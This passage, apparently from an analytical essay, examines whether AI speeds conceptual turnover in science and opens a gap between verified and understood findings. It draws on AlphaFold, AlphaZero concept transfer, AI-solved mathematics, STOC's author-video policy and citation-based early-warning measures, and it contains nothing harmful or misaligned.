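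Djajadikerta's second argument also applies to those systems. An AI system that generates research ideas needs some way to rank them, and the easiest way is to check how well the ideas fit what scientists already accept. A radical idea would do badly on that test, as it often does with human reviewers.

Tang and Yang (2026) provide some direct evidence in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*. They had AI agents generate 219,655 research ideas, using five agent designs and five language models. The ideas were more alike than human papers in the same area, and stayed much closer to the literature the agents started from than later human work did. But these were unfiltered suggestions. Scientists using such agents can discard the obvious ideas and pursue the rare unusual one, so the average suggestion may be a poor guide to which ideas a field takes up.

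How researchers use AI also seems to matter. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) compared AI research with other research in a sample of over a million papers. Papers that applied an existing AI model to a problem tended to combine existing knowledge in unusual ways, but their link with new phrases, a rough sign of new concepts, was weaker. That link was stronger when researchers had adapted the AI to their problem, though some of the new phrases may only name the adapted methods.

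### Discoveries that changed what people do

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that it was about AI "very much like the LLMs of July 2025", while the optimists they were answering had much more capable future systems in mind. The objection is stronger now that language models can solve major open problems in mathematics. But more capable AI could still entrench existing theories, since solving a problem needn't change the theory behind it.

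But more capable AI might change which research is worth doing. The economist Joshua Gans has modelled AI as a technology that fills the gaps between things people already know. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), weak or moderately capable AI in his model makes familiar topics easier to work on, so scientists do more incremental research. Only sufficiently capable AI leads them to attempt more novel work. If Gans is right, the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found, mostly with older systems, might later reverse. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* also treats the narrowing as evidence about current tools, and suggests that stronger systems could counter it by deliberately varying their assumptions and methods.

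AI has led players of the board game Go to take up new ideas and drop old ones. David Silver, who helped develop AlphaGo Zero at DeepMind, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) how the system learned by playing against itself for 40 days. It rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over many centuries, then abandoned some of them for sequences of its own. Top players now study the new sequences and use them in competition.

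New ideas are easier to test in Go than in science, because a player can see whether they win. Djajadikerta concedes that self-play produced highly original chess, but argues that science has no equivalent score for choosing between theories. In 1905, Albert Einstein's special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's older theory explained the known experiments about equally well, and relativity's advantages became clear only later.

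In some parts of science, however, researchers can test an idea directly. Dharna and colleagues mention algorithms that proposed quantum optics experiments that researchers first dismissed as impossible and later confirmed. A successful experiment can persuade scientists to take up an idea, even one from outside their usual way of thinking.

AI can draw scientists towards neglected topics, and the best-measured example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. In July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of its predicted structures. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure, which had been neglected, then rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. They have so far found no similar shift in early drug development.

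AlphaFold changed which proteins biologists studied more than how they thought about proteins. Biologists kept determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate, often using the predictions to help, so the new method had not displaced the old one. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the AlphaFold paper does not score as disruptive on the disruption index. They offer this as a case of the index missing a breakthrough, but the low score may be right if the index is meant to measure turnover.

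## Does faster turnover mean that people understand less of science?

Faster turnover doesn't by itself mean that people understand less. A field can replace its ideas quickly while its members understand more than before. Its members can also fall behind its results while its concepts stay the same, which may be happening in mathematics in 2026. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a measure of understanding that doesn't rely on citations or vocabulary.

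### Verified and understood findings

Hoda Heidari and Aydin Mohseni distinguish between verified and understood findings in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*. They call a finding verified once researchers have checked it by methods their field accepts, such as replication or a computer-checked proof. It counts as understood only if people in the field can also explain, defend and contest it. No one person has to grasp the whole finding, but humans must grasp its parts between them and pass their understanding on to new researchers.

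Doctors have long used verified findings that nobody fully understood. Heidari and Mohseni cite lithium, and general anaesthesia, which doctors used for more than a century without fully knowing how it worked. Carter, in *The Legibility Problem*, adds the diabetes drug metformin, which millions of people have taken over about 70 years although its mechanism is still partly unknown. Heidari and Mohseni would likewise let doctors use an AI-discovered treatment once trials had shown that it worked, while others studied why.

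Their main condition is that a paper reporting a result found by AI must state whether any human can explain why it holds, and later papers that rely on the result must repeat that statement. Otherwise, dozens of arguments could look well understood while relying on a finding that nobody understands.

Such a label is easier to enforce than a rule about how authors may use AI. Nobody can see whether a researcher formed an interpretation before asking a chatbot, but a reviewer can ask the researcher to defend it. Still, a yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a result that one specialist can explain from one that every graduate student learns, and authors have an incentive to say yes.

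Heidari and Mohseni describe the gap between verified and understood findings as one indicator of a field's dependence on AI, and leave each field to decide how large a gap it will accept. Metformin shows that such gaps also arise without AI, so a field would need to know how large its gap was before it adopted AI. A field could also depend heavily on AI and have no gap, if AI systems explained their results well enough for everyone to follow, even though nobody could have produced those results alone. Heidari and Mohseni count the ability to carry on without a particular AI system as part of understanding, but a label that records only whether someone can explain a result would not show whether that ability had been lost.

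### Hasn't science always relied on trust?

Most scientists rely on results they could not check themselves. Few physicists can derive everything their instruments depend on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Some philosophers therefore see nothing new in relying on AI. One of them, Ortmann, argues that scientists can rely on an AI system if it has proved reliable.

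Heidari and Mohseni reply that trust in human experts is different because experts understand their results, and colleagues can question these experts and hold them to account. If no human understands an AI system's result, there is nobody to ask. When researchers gave up a skill in the past, specialists, toolmakers or teachers usually kept it. AI can take over a task without anyone keeping the skill, and it can also take over the checking by which people would have noticed mistakes.

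They compare this with the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof in which a computer had checked more cases than any person could. Mathematicians argued over whether this was a proof or only showed that the theorem was true. They came to accept it partly because people had devised the strategy and understood the program. An AI-generated proof may have no strategy that a person understands.

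The reply holds for results that nobody understands, but it doesn't show how common they will be. People can learn from AI. If a mathematician questions an AI system about its proof until she can defend the argument herself, she now understands the result. The size of the gap therefore depends on how fast people can do this compared with how fast new results arrive.

### Turning the gap into a number

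Suppose a field verifies 100 findings in the first year and 50% more each year after that. Its members can absorb up to 120 findings a year, in the order they arrive.

| Year | Newly verified | Newly understood | Backlog at year's end | Share of all findings understood | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0 years |
| 2 | 150 | 120 | 30 | 88% | 0.2 years |
| 3 | 225 | 120 | 135 | 72% | 0.6 years |
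| 4 | 338 | 120 | 353 | 57% | 1.1 years |

The lag is the age of the finding that people have just understood. By the end of year three, they have understood 340 findings. The field had verified 250 by the end of year two, so the 340th was the 90th of the 225 verified in year three. If findings are verified at an even rate, it was verified 0.4 of the way through the year and is now 0.6 years old.

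A finding verified at the end of year four has 353 others ahead of it. At 120 a year, people will take about 2.9 years (353/120) to reach it, much longer than 1.1 years. When a backlog is growing, the lag on recently absorbed work understates the delay for new work.

In this example, people understand a smaller share of their field's findings each year, but the total they understand grows from 100 findings after the first year to 460 after the fourth. Whether they "understand less of science" depends on whether that means the share or the total. The share matters more if people have to act on everything that has been verified. *The Industrialization of Research* points out that people who use a theory they can't follow can't, for example, find its errors or know where it stops working.

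If AI also helped people learn, they could absorb more than 120 findings a year. Doubling that number once, to 240, would delay the decline by about two years: 88% of findings would be understood after year four, the same share as after year two in the table. To prevent a backlog altogether, the number of findings people can absorb each year would have to keep growing as fast as the number of new findings.

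The count also gives a landmark theorem and a minor lemma equal weight. Heidari and Mohseni want people to work first on findings that many others depend on, or whose failure would be costly. If researchers in a field did this well, they could understand nearly everything important in it while the share of all its findings that they understood fell to 57%. A useful version of the measure would therefore weight each finding by how much other work relies on it.

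Measures of turnover might not show any of this, and the age of references could rise or fall. If authors cited only findings they had understood, the newest work in their reference lists at the end of year four would be 1.1 years old, and their references would get older as the backlog grew. If they cited new findings without understanding them, the growing number of findings would by itself make their references younger. In both cases, the most cited works might stay the most cited, as Chu and Evans found in large fields, and textbooks might barely change.

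### Mathematics in 2026

In early September 2026, OpenAI used AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. It asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. According to Hong (2026), in *"AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협"⋯필즈상 25인의 경고* ("AI maths-solving a threat to human intellectual activity": a warning from 25 Fields medallists), the work took 88 hours. Thousands of agents exchanged 2.7 million messages. Reading them at ten seconds each would take a person 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work. Mathematicians only need to follow the finished argument, but they can't realistically retrace how the agents found it.

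Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* reports that the 25 medallists issued their declaration about a week after the announcement. The declaration, which Tao also signed, explains that famous problems used to matter so much because solving one was a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians could then absorb. A solved problem was therefore an indicator of understanding, but it stopped being a reliable one when AI could produce the solution before anyone had the insight.

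Mathematicians can't close the gap just by reading AI proofs. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that nobody gains a deep understanding passively, which is why mathematics courses set problems and doctoral students write dissertations. AI solutions also tend to be cryptic and full of needless calculation, even when they are correct and contain important new ideas. The "technical debt" in the title is a software term for quick work that someone will have to tidy up later.

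Cohn contrasts two human examples. Maryna Viazovska solved a problem he had worked on for years, and her solution opened up new lines of research to which he could contribute. Shinichi Mochizuki announced a proof of the abc conjecture that other mathematicians have not been able to follow fully. Cohn says that even if we assume for the sake of argument that the proof is valid, it has had little of the impact one would hope for. Mochizuki's case shows that people can also write proofs that others can't absorb, though his never became a verified finding in Heidari and Mohseni's sense.

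In October, OpenAI released a large set of further results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, many with proofs that the proof assistant Lean can check. *Why are we even doing all this?* (Gambhir, 2026), a satirical essay by a particle physicist, describes them as 700 obscure and barely readable facts that "*might* be true". That doubt is unfair to the results with Lean proofs. The complaint that nobody understands the results is harder to dismiss, because a Lean check can confirm that a theorem holds without helping anyone see why.

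Some of the backlog may come from how mathematicians reward one another. Cohn notes that they give less credit for clarifying a discovery than for making it, even to someone who understands it better than its discoverer. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Pachter (2026) agrees with the medallists about AI companies but says that the mathematical community doesn't put understanding first either. If so, better incentives could help people absorb more results each year, whatever AI companies do.

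Others expect the meaning of understanding to change. Nguyen replies in Proofs and Prompts that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI system's work, as it already does for some human work. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, says that technology has repeatedly transformed mathematics. But Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medallist, warns in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians could lose their direct experience of understanding. A group of mathematicians could interpret an AI proof and still lose the ability to find a similar one themselves.

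It isn't clear whether conceptual turnover has risen in mathematics, since solving an old problem needn't change the concepts behind it. The proofs may contain methods that will eventually change the field, but other people's papers would show the change only after they had learned to use those methods. In that case, turnover would rise once understanding had started to catch up.

A proof that fails to cite its sources can also get too high a disruption score, like the papers that databases recorded without references. The medallists complain that companies announce solutions too quickly to cite earlier work properly. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, says that OpenAI imitated an approach his group had developed over months. OpenAI says it had no access to that research.

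### Asking authors to explain their work

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now asks authors to show that they understand what they submit. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says this is because AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem, the area or why anyone cares. The committee fears that authors will give talks and be unable to answer basic questions about their own papers.

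For STOC 2027, each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which a human author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and how the work relates to earlier research. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides, but the *Author Video Instructions* require one of them to appear on screen and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The committee treats a paper without a video as withdrawn.

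The rules also address volume. Each author may appear on at most five submissions, and STOC requires every listed author to be human. The two previous conferences had about 800 submissions each. The committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time, and STOC's public list shows 1,665. Explaining results also takes the audience's time. If every paper had a video, watching each one once would take between 555 and 830 hours, or roughly six to eight hours for each of the 99 committee members. With three viewers per video, each member would spend 17 to 25 hours.

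A video of an author explaining a paper tests understanding more directly than a citation does, but the author can rehearse an explanation written by AI, and viewers can't ask follow-up questions. The videos are private, so outsiders can't use them to compare one year with the next. They also show only whether the author can explain the paper, while comprehension lag depends on whether other people can explain it and build on it.

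### When people keep up with rapid change

In the 1920s, physics papers lost citations faster and faster, a sign of fast turnover, while physicists' understanding grew. By the end of the decade, quantum mechanics let them explain features of atomic light that had baffled them at the start. Many physicists found the new theory strange, and some never accepted it, so "keeping up" here means that the community as a whole could explain more.

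Chess is the closest recent example involving AI, although it is a game. Carter says that players study chess programs' moves extensively and that today's top grandmasters are stronger than those of any earlier generation. Yet the best programs often play in ways that even grandmasters can't fully explain. As in the table, people have learned more while falling further behind what machines can do.

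The role of human judgement has also shrunk. In 2005, two amateurs working with three ordinary computers won a tournament against grandmasters and supercomputers. After 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in under four hours and beat every rival, a human partner no longer added anything. Chess players could therefore keep improving their understanding of the game, but they could no longer improve the machine's play.

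### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether people can learn ideas that an AI system developed by itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they looked inside AlphaZero for chess concepts that people didn't appear to use, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

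AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers, z. To find a concept, the researchers compared a line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered. They looked for a second list of numbers, v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ stands for a position in the chosen line and z⁻ for the matching position in a worse one. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the condition holds, v picks out something that is more strongly present in the plan AlphaZero preferred.

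Most of the candidate concepts were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. They first checked whether each concept could be taught to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They used the latest version that agreed with the final one on fewer than a fifth of the relevant moves, and this test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only concepts that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest and left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

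Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. They first tried the puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's solutions without explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
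| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, and their combined success rate nearly doubled. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance left Black's king exposed, so White could later sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster went from solving none of the four puzzles on this concept to solving two.

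The experiment shows that learning of this kind is possible, but only roughly how much took place. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, so the standard error must be at least 0.3. With an error of 0.3, the gain would still be more than two and a half standard errors above zero.

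A bigger problem is that no comparison group tried both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The second set may have been easier by chance. The researchers also acknowledge that the solutions may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. They doubt this mattered much, since players at this level already look for moves that aren't obvious.

The grandmasters also learned something narrower than understanding in Heidari and Mohseni's sense. They found more of AlphaZero's moves, but the experiment didn't test whether they could state the concept, argue against it or teach it to someone else. Schut and colleagues admit that they can't say exactly what the puzzles for one concept have in common. The grandmasters may have gained a feel for the concept, which is valuable in chess but may not be enough in a science, where researchers have to justify their conclusions.

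### Believing that one understands

People's own reports of how well they understand something are a poor substitute for a test. In a 2024 *Nature* article, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned that AI tools could create "illusions of understanding", in which scientists believe they understand more about the world than they do. Scientists might then produce more while understanding less, without noticing.

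This is a problem for Heidari and Mohseni's labels, because authors who wrongly believe they understand a result would honestly mark it as understood. Surveys of scientists would have the same weakness. In the chess experiment, the grandmasters called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "very interesting", but only their answers to new puzzles gave evidence that they had learned the ideas.

Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which people learned to use a new library of ready-made code. Those who had help from AI later understood the library's concepts less well and were worse at finding errors than those who worked without it, and they did not save a significant amount of time. Measured turnover would have been the same in both groups, because everyone had adopted the new library.

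## Could these measures give early warning?

How useful conceptual turnover is as a warning depends on how often a change in it is followed by a serious comprehension lag. No study has measured this, but researchers have applied similar measures to past scientific revolutions, and others have tested forecasts of which research topics will grow. Their results give some idea of how well an indicator of comprehension lag might work.

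### What a warning needs

A leading indicator has to predict a defined event, but "serious comprehension lag" has no agreed definition. One possible definition is that a field would be in serious lag if independent specialists, when tested, could explain fewer than half of a random sample of the results it had established two years earlier. Without a definition like this, anyone could look back at a troubled field and claim that the indicator had worked.

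Forecasts of emerging research topics have often lacked a rule of this kind. In *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, Gracia (2026) found no company or public programme that publishes verdicts on its past lists of such topics. He proposes that, before anyone can know the outcome, forecasters fix the date, the full set of candidates, the rule for judging success, and what a random draw from the same candidates would achieve. In his test on biomedical papers, a topic succeeds if, three years after the forecast, it has at least 100 papers a year and at least three times as many as in the year before the forecast. Only one in 70 tracked topics meets both conditions.

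A warning also has to leave enough time to act, and lead time is easy to exaggerate. Gracia's software, run on old data, dates the rise of the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir to July 2011, 29 months before US regulators approved it. Other reasonable ways of setting the date cut the lead to as little as seven months. Gracia picked this case because it is famous, and says it proves nothing.

To judge an early warning, we also need to know its false alarm rate and how often guessing would succeed. Gracia's software made 120 picks for 2017 to 2022, and 85 of them succeeded. It chooses only from a pool of promising candidates, and random draws from that pool would have given 26.7 successes, so the software did about three times better than guessing from the same pool. It looks 47 times better when compared with random draws from all the topics he tracked, which would have given about 1.8 successes.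 He also developed the software knowing which topics had succeeded, so a fair test will have to wait until 2029 and 2030, when he will judge lists that he has sealed in advance.

Trying many methods and reporting only the best can also make a chance result look like predictive skill. When Gracia shuffled the outcomes 20,000 times and kept the best of all the methods he had tried, that method scored as many as 47 successes by chance. Researchers have published dozens of variants of the turnover measures, so for almost any past event, at least one variant would probably seem to have predicted it.

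The indicator has to keep working once people know about it. Authors could easily cite newer work, but removing an old work from a field's list of most cited works is much harder, because many authors would have to cite other works instead. Measures can also fail without any cheating, as word counts did when language models changed how scientists write.

### Reference stability in collagen research

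In 1977 Henry Small, one of the researchers behind the plate tectonics study, looked for a change of framework in research on collagen, the main protein in skin and bone. He measured reference stability, the share of a field's core references that survives from one period to the next. A core reference is a work that many of the field's papers cite in a given year, often together with other such works. If A and B are the sets of core references in two years, then

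reference stability = (works in both A and B) / (works in A or B or both).

The collagen core had five works in 1970. By 1971 it had lost one and gained none, so its stability was 4/5, or 0.80. Biochemists then discovered procollagen, the molecule from which cells make collagen, and many of them turned from studying collagen's structure to studying how cells produce it. According to *Mapping the Structure of Science*, a chapter by Eugene Garfield, stability fell to 0.31 between 1971 and 1972. Between 1971 and 1973 it was zero, because none of the 1971 works was still in the core.

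In *Paradigm shifts. Part I. Collagen*, Stegmann (2014) repeated the test on 4,820 papers found by keyword. He varied how often papers had to cite a work, alone and together with other works, for it to count as core.

| Three-year span | Small | Stegmann, strictest threshold | Stegmann, looser threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1971 | – | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1970–1972 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 1971–1973 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
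| 1972–1974 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 1973–1975 | – | 0 | 0.20 |

The figure dips clearly in 1971–1973 under the looser threshold. Under the strictest one, it is lowest in 1973–1975, after the change was over, which would have been a false alarm. Stegmann suggests that collagen research may have been branching out by then. He also warns that five spans are too few to show how low the figure falls in ordinary times.

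No one could have calculated the zero before early 1974, when the citations for 1973 were complete. By then the discovery was more than two years old. The fall from 0.80 to 0.31 would have been visible a year earlier, in early 1973, but a value of 0.31 probably would not have justified alarm.

Figures from a 1976 paper by Small himself, reprinted in *Gems from our Digitization Project* (2015), cast doubt on this. He followed core works across all the natural sciences from 1973 to 1974. There were 8,042 in the first year and 8,917 in the second, with 4,046 in common. Stability for science as a whole was therefore 4,046/12,913, which is also 0.31. The comparison is rough because Small grouped the works differently in the two studies, but it suggests that collagen research in the middle of its revolution was changing about as fast as the average specialty.

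An alarm set to go off at zero would have been no better. Small divided the core works of 1973 into 1,610 clusters, each roughly a specialty, and 38% of the clusters had no work left in any cluster a year later. Many of these had only about three works each, so a few citations more or less could make them vanish. Small concluded that large departures from a normal rate might matter more than the rate itself. Collagen research was unusually stable before it changed, but an observer would have needed many years of earlier data to recognise this.

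A warning that understanding was falling behind in collagen research would have been wrong, even if it had come in time. In late 1974 Small asked 24 collagen researchers about recent developments, without telling them about his citation analysis. Of the eleven who answered in full, ten said that the field had gone through a major change, and nine attributed it to procollagen. Those who replied may have been better informed than the rest, but they don't seem to have fallen behind, so this looks like a case of fast turnover without a serious comprehension lag.

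### The break in retrovirus research

In June 1970 Howard Temin and Satoshi Mizutani, and separately David Baltimore, reported that certain tumour viruses contain an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Most biologists had believed genetic information passed only from DNA to RNA and then to protein. The enzyme became known as reverse transcriptase, and the viruses as retroviruses.

Stegmann (2014), in *Paradigm shifts. Part II. Reverse Transcriptase*, applied Small's method to 5,431 papers on these viruses from 1966 to 1975. Reference stability was 0.11–0.20 between 1969 and 1971, fell to 0.04–0.07 between 1970 and 1972, depending on the threshold, and recovered to 0.12–0.15 between 1971 and 1973. Comparisons of one year with the next showed no break.

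At the strictest threshold, the core had 16 works in 1970 and 31 in 1972. Only two were in both, which gives 2/45, or 0.04. Those two were the June 1970 reports that started the revolution, and the formula counted them as continuity even though every older work had left the core.

The break would have become measurable in early 1973, two and a half years after the discovery. Simpler signs appeared sooner. Both reports were among the field's most co-cited works in 1970, so a list of works new to that group would have included them by early 1971. The phrase "reverse transcriptase" was absent from titles in 1970 and appeared in about 1% of them in 1971. Someone counting words would have noticed it by early 1972, but only by looking for new phrases, because the original reports called the enzyme "RNA-dependent DNA polymerase".

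Virologists could read the reports in *Nature*, so they didn't need any of these signs. Reference stability confirmed a change they already knew about. It could still be useful to outsiders, such as a funder watching hundreds of fields. Even a late sign of turnover might come early enough to warn of a comprehension lag that built up afterwards, but neither of Stegmann's studies measured such a lag.

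The retrovirus data also show how growth can lower reference stability. The number of papers rose by half between 1970 and 1972, while the threshold stayed at 15 citations, so more works could reach it. Even if all 16 core works from 1970 had survived, stability would have been only 16/31, or 0.52. The recent surge in papers could have the same effect in any field measured with a fixed threshold. Comparing lists of fixed length, such as the 50 most cited works, removes this problem. It also avoids the meaningless zeros that Stegmann found at the strictest threshold for 1966–1968 and 1967–1969, when very few works qualified.

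### Words in the Chemical Revolution

Researchers studying older revolutions have to rely on the words in published texts. In *Modeling Changing Scientific Concepts with Complex Networks*, Aguilar-Valdez and Degaetano-Ortlieb (2026) studied how chemists came to use oxygen instead of phlogiston to explain burning. They took 2,337 texts published by the Royal Society in London between the 1750s and the 1800s and grouped them by decade. For each decade, they used software to sort the vocabulary into six topics, each with a core of ten typical words and a wider periphery. They then linked texts that covered similar topics.

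In the 1780s the relevant topic centred on "air", with "acid" among its core words. By the 1800s "acid" had become central and "oxygen" had appeared at the periphery, while "phlogiston" and "calx", the old word for a metal oxide, had disappeared. The variety of topics shrank until about 1780 and then grew. The texts also became more densely linked, going from 30,000 links in the first decade to about 63,000 in the last, and the boundaries between groups of texts blurred. Aguilar-Valdez and Degaetano-Ortlieb suggest that this mixing may have made it harder for chemists to communicate, which would be a kind of comprehension lag. They infer this from the shape of the network rather than from evidence of what chemists understood.

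The method could not have given early warning at the time. Antoine Lavoisier had set out the new chemistry by 1789, but the full data for the 1780s would not have existed until 1790, and the switch from "air" to "acid" appears only in the data for the 1800s. Shorter periods would help, though they would contain fewer texts. A more serious problem is that the researchers selected texts containing words that later scholars had linked to the discovery of oxygen, and nobody in 1775 could have known to search for those words. The collection also leaves out Lavoisier's articles in French, so it shows how a revolution that took place largely in Paris reached London.

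### Why successful cases mislead

Researchers chose to study collagen, retroviruses and the Chemical Revolution because they knew that a revolution had happened. Such cases can show that a measure sometimes moves when a framework changes, but not how often it moves in fields where nothing important is happening.

Ecologists have had the same problem predicting sudden collapses, such as the death of a coral reef. When a system is slowly losing its ability to recover, its fluctuations should become larger and last longer. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated animal populations under conditions that never changed, so any collapse happened by chance. The 266 collapsed populations they examined were more likely than the others to show these warning signs, because a population that dies out by chance has usually just had a long run of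 bad luck. Anyone who tested the signs only on collapsed populations would wrongly conclude that they worked.

The same could happen with scientific fields. If a field's core references change a lot by chance, historians may be more likely to notice it and call the change a revolution. A fair test would take every field in a database, or a random sample, and calculate the measure before anyone looked at what happened next. *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research* (2020) did this for growth, with three-year forecasts for about 100,000 research communities. By contrast, Gracia describes a study by the US National Institutes of Health that found a citation pattern appearing more than five years before breakthroughs in biomedicine. That study tested the pattern on 21 breakthroughs linked to major prizes, so the results don't show how often the pattern appears without a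 breakthrough.

Even measures with good theory behind them need this kind of test. The ecologists' warning signs have a firm mathematical basis, but *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that in bee hives they gave no actionable warning of a colony's collapse. The theory linking conceptual turnover to comprehension lag is much looser.

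### One alarm in eight

Suppose that 2% of fields develop a serious comprehension lag each year. An indicator gives an alarm in 70% of those fields, and also in 10% of the others. Both figures would be respectable for a new measure. Among 1,000 fields, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious lag | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| No serious lag | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 112 | 888 | 1,000 |

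Only 14 of the 112 alarms are real, or one in eight. The general formula, with b for the share of fields that develop a lag, h for the share of those that the indicator catches and f for the share of the others in which it gives a false alarm, is

share of alarms that are real = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f).

Most alarms are false because there are 49 times as many fields without a lag as with one. To make half of the alarms real while still catching 70% of lags, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.4%. A stricter threshold would lower this rate but miss more real lags. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) argues that anyone proposing a warning signal should state this trade-off for the data they have.

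Gracia reports that Khanbayov and Kurban took the rare step of fixing their criteria for emerging topics in advance and then checking the results. They caught 63% of the topics that emerged, and 27% of their alarms were real. So high a share of real alarms was possible because 13.5% of all topics emerged. Their figures imply false alarms in about 27% of the topics that did not emerge. With the same performance and an event that affected only 2% of fields, one alarm in 22 would be real. The 2% is invented, since nobody has measured how common serious lags are, but the performance figures may be generous.

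Using two indicators together could help a great deal if their errors were independent. If each had the rates in the table, both would go off in about ten of the 20 fields with a lag and in about ten of the 980 without one, so half of the joint alarms would be real. But the turnover measures' errors are not independent. A jump in the number of papers makes reference lists younger and lowers reference stability at the same time, so both measures could easily give the same false alarm. Pairing a turnover measure with a different kind of indicator, such as a test of what specialists can explain, would help more.

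An indicator with one real alarm in eight can still be useful if the response takes little effort and does little harm. An alarm raises the chance of a serious lag from 2% to 12.5%, and the absence of one lowers it to 0.7%. That would justify testing specialists in the 112 fields with an alarm before those in the other 888, but not slowing down research in any of them.

### How late each measure would be

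If researchers began to change a field's framework in December 2026, the main measures could first reflect it at very different times:

| Measure | What it requires | Earliest sign |
|---|---|---|
| Words and reference lists in preprints | New preprints | Early 2027 |
| Disruption index, short window | 12 to 24 months of citations | December 2027 to December 2028 |
| Reference stability over three years | Complete citations for 2026 and 2028 | Early 2029 |
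| Disruption index, usual window | Five years of citations | December 2031 |
| Textbooks | A new edition, or several | About 2030, or 2040 at the pace of plate tectonics |

These are the earliest dates, because a new framework needs time to spread. The fastest measures are also the easiest to distort, while slower ones depend more on what scientists have come to rely on.

Waiting tends to improve accuracy as well. *Topics Emerged in the Biomedical Field and Their Characteristics* (2021) tried to predict which newly named medical topics would take off. It scored its predictions with the critical success index, which is correct alarms divided by the sum of correct alarms, false alarms and missed events. Predictions made three years after a topic got its official name scored 33.5%, and the score peaked at six years. The indicator in the example would score 14/(14 + 98 + 6), or 12%, on the same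 index.

How much delay is tolerable depends on how fast AI research ability is growing, which researchers now measure directly. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had AI models design experiments for eight AI research tasks, while a separate AI system wrote and ran the code. They scored each model by comparing the computing time it needed to reach a result with the time the best human expert on the task needed. A model that needs 10 hours where the expert needs 20 scores 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, and the leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025.

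If that rate continued, scores would rise 16-fold in the year it takes to calculate the fastest disruption score, and 256-fold in two years. It may well not continue, since the trend covers less than a year of models and the 95% range for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the quality of the final results, regardless of computing time. On that measure, scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration, which would mean about a threefold rise in two years. The tasks also had quick, clear feedback. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

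Forecasts of AI research ability have also moved faster than most turnover measures could. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote that its expected dates had hardly changed (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). In November, its forecasters all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They mean AI that a company would choose to keep over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

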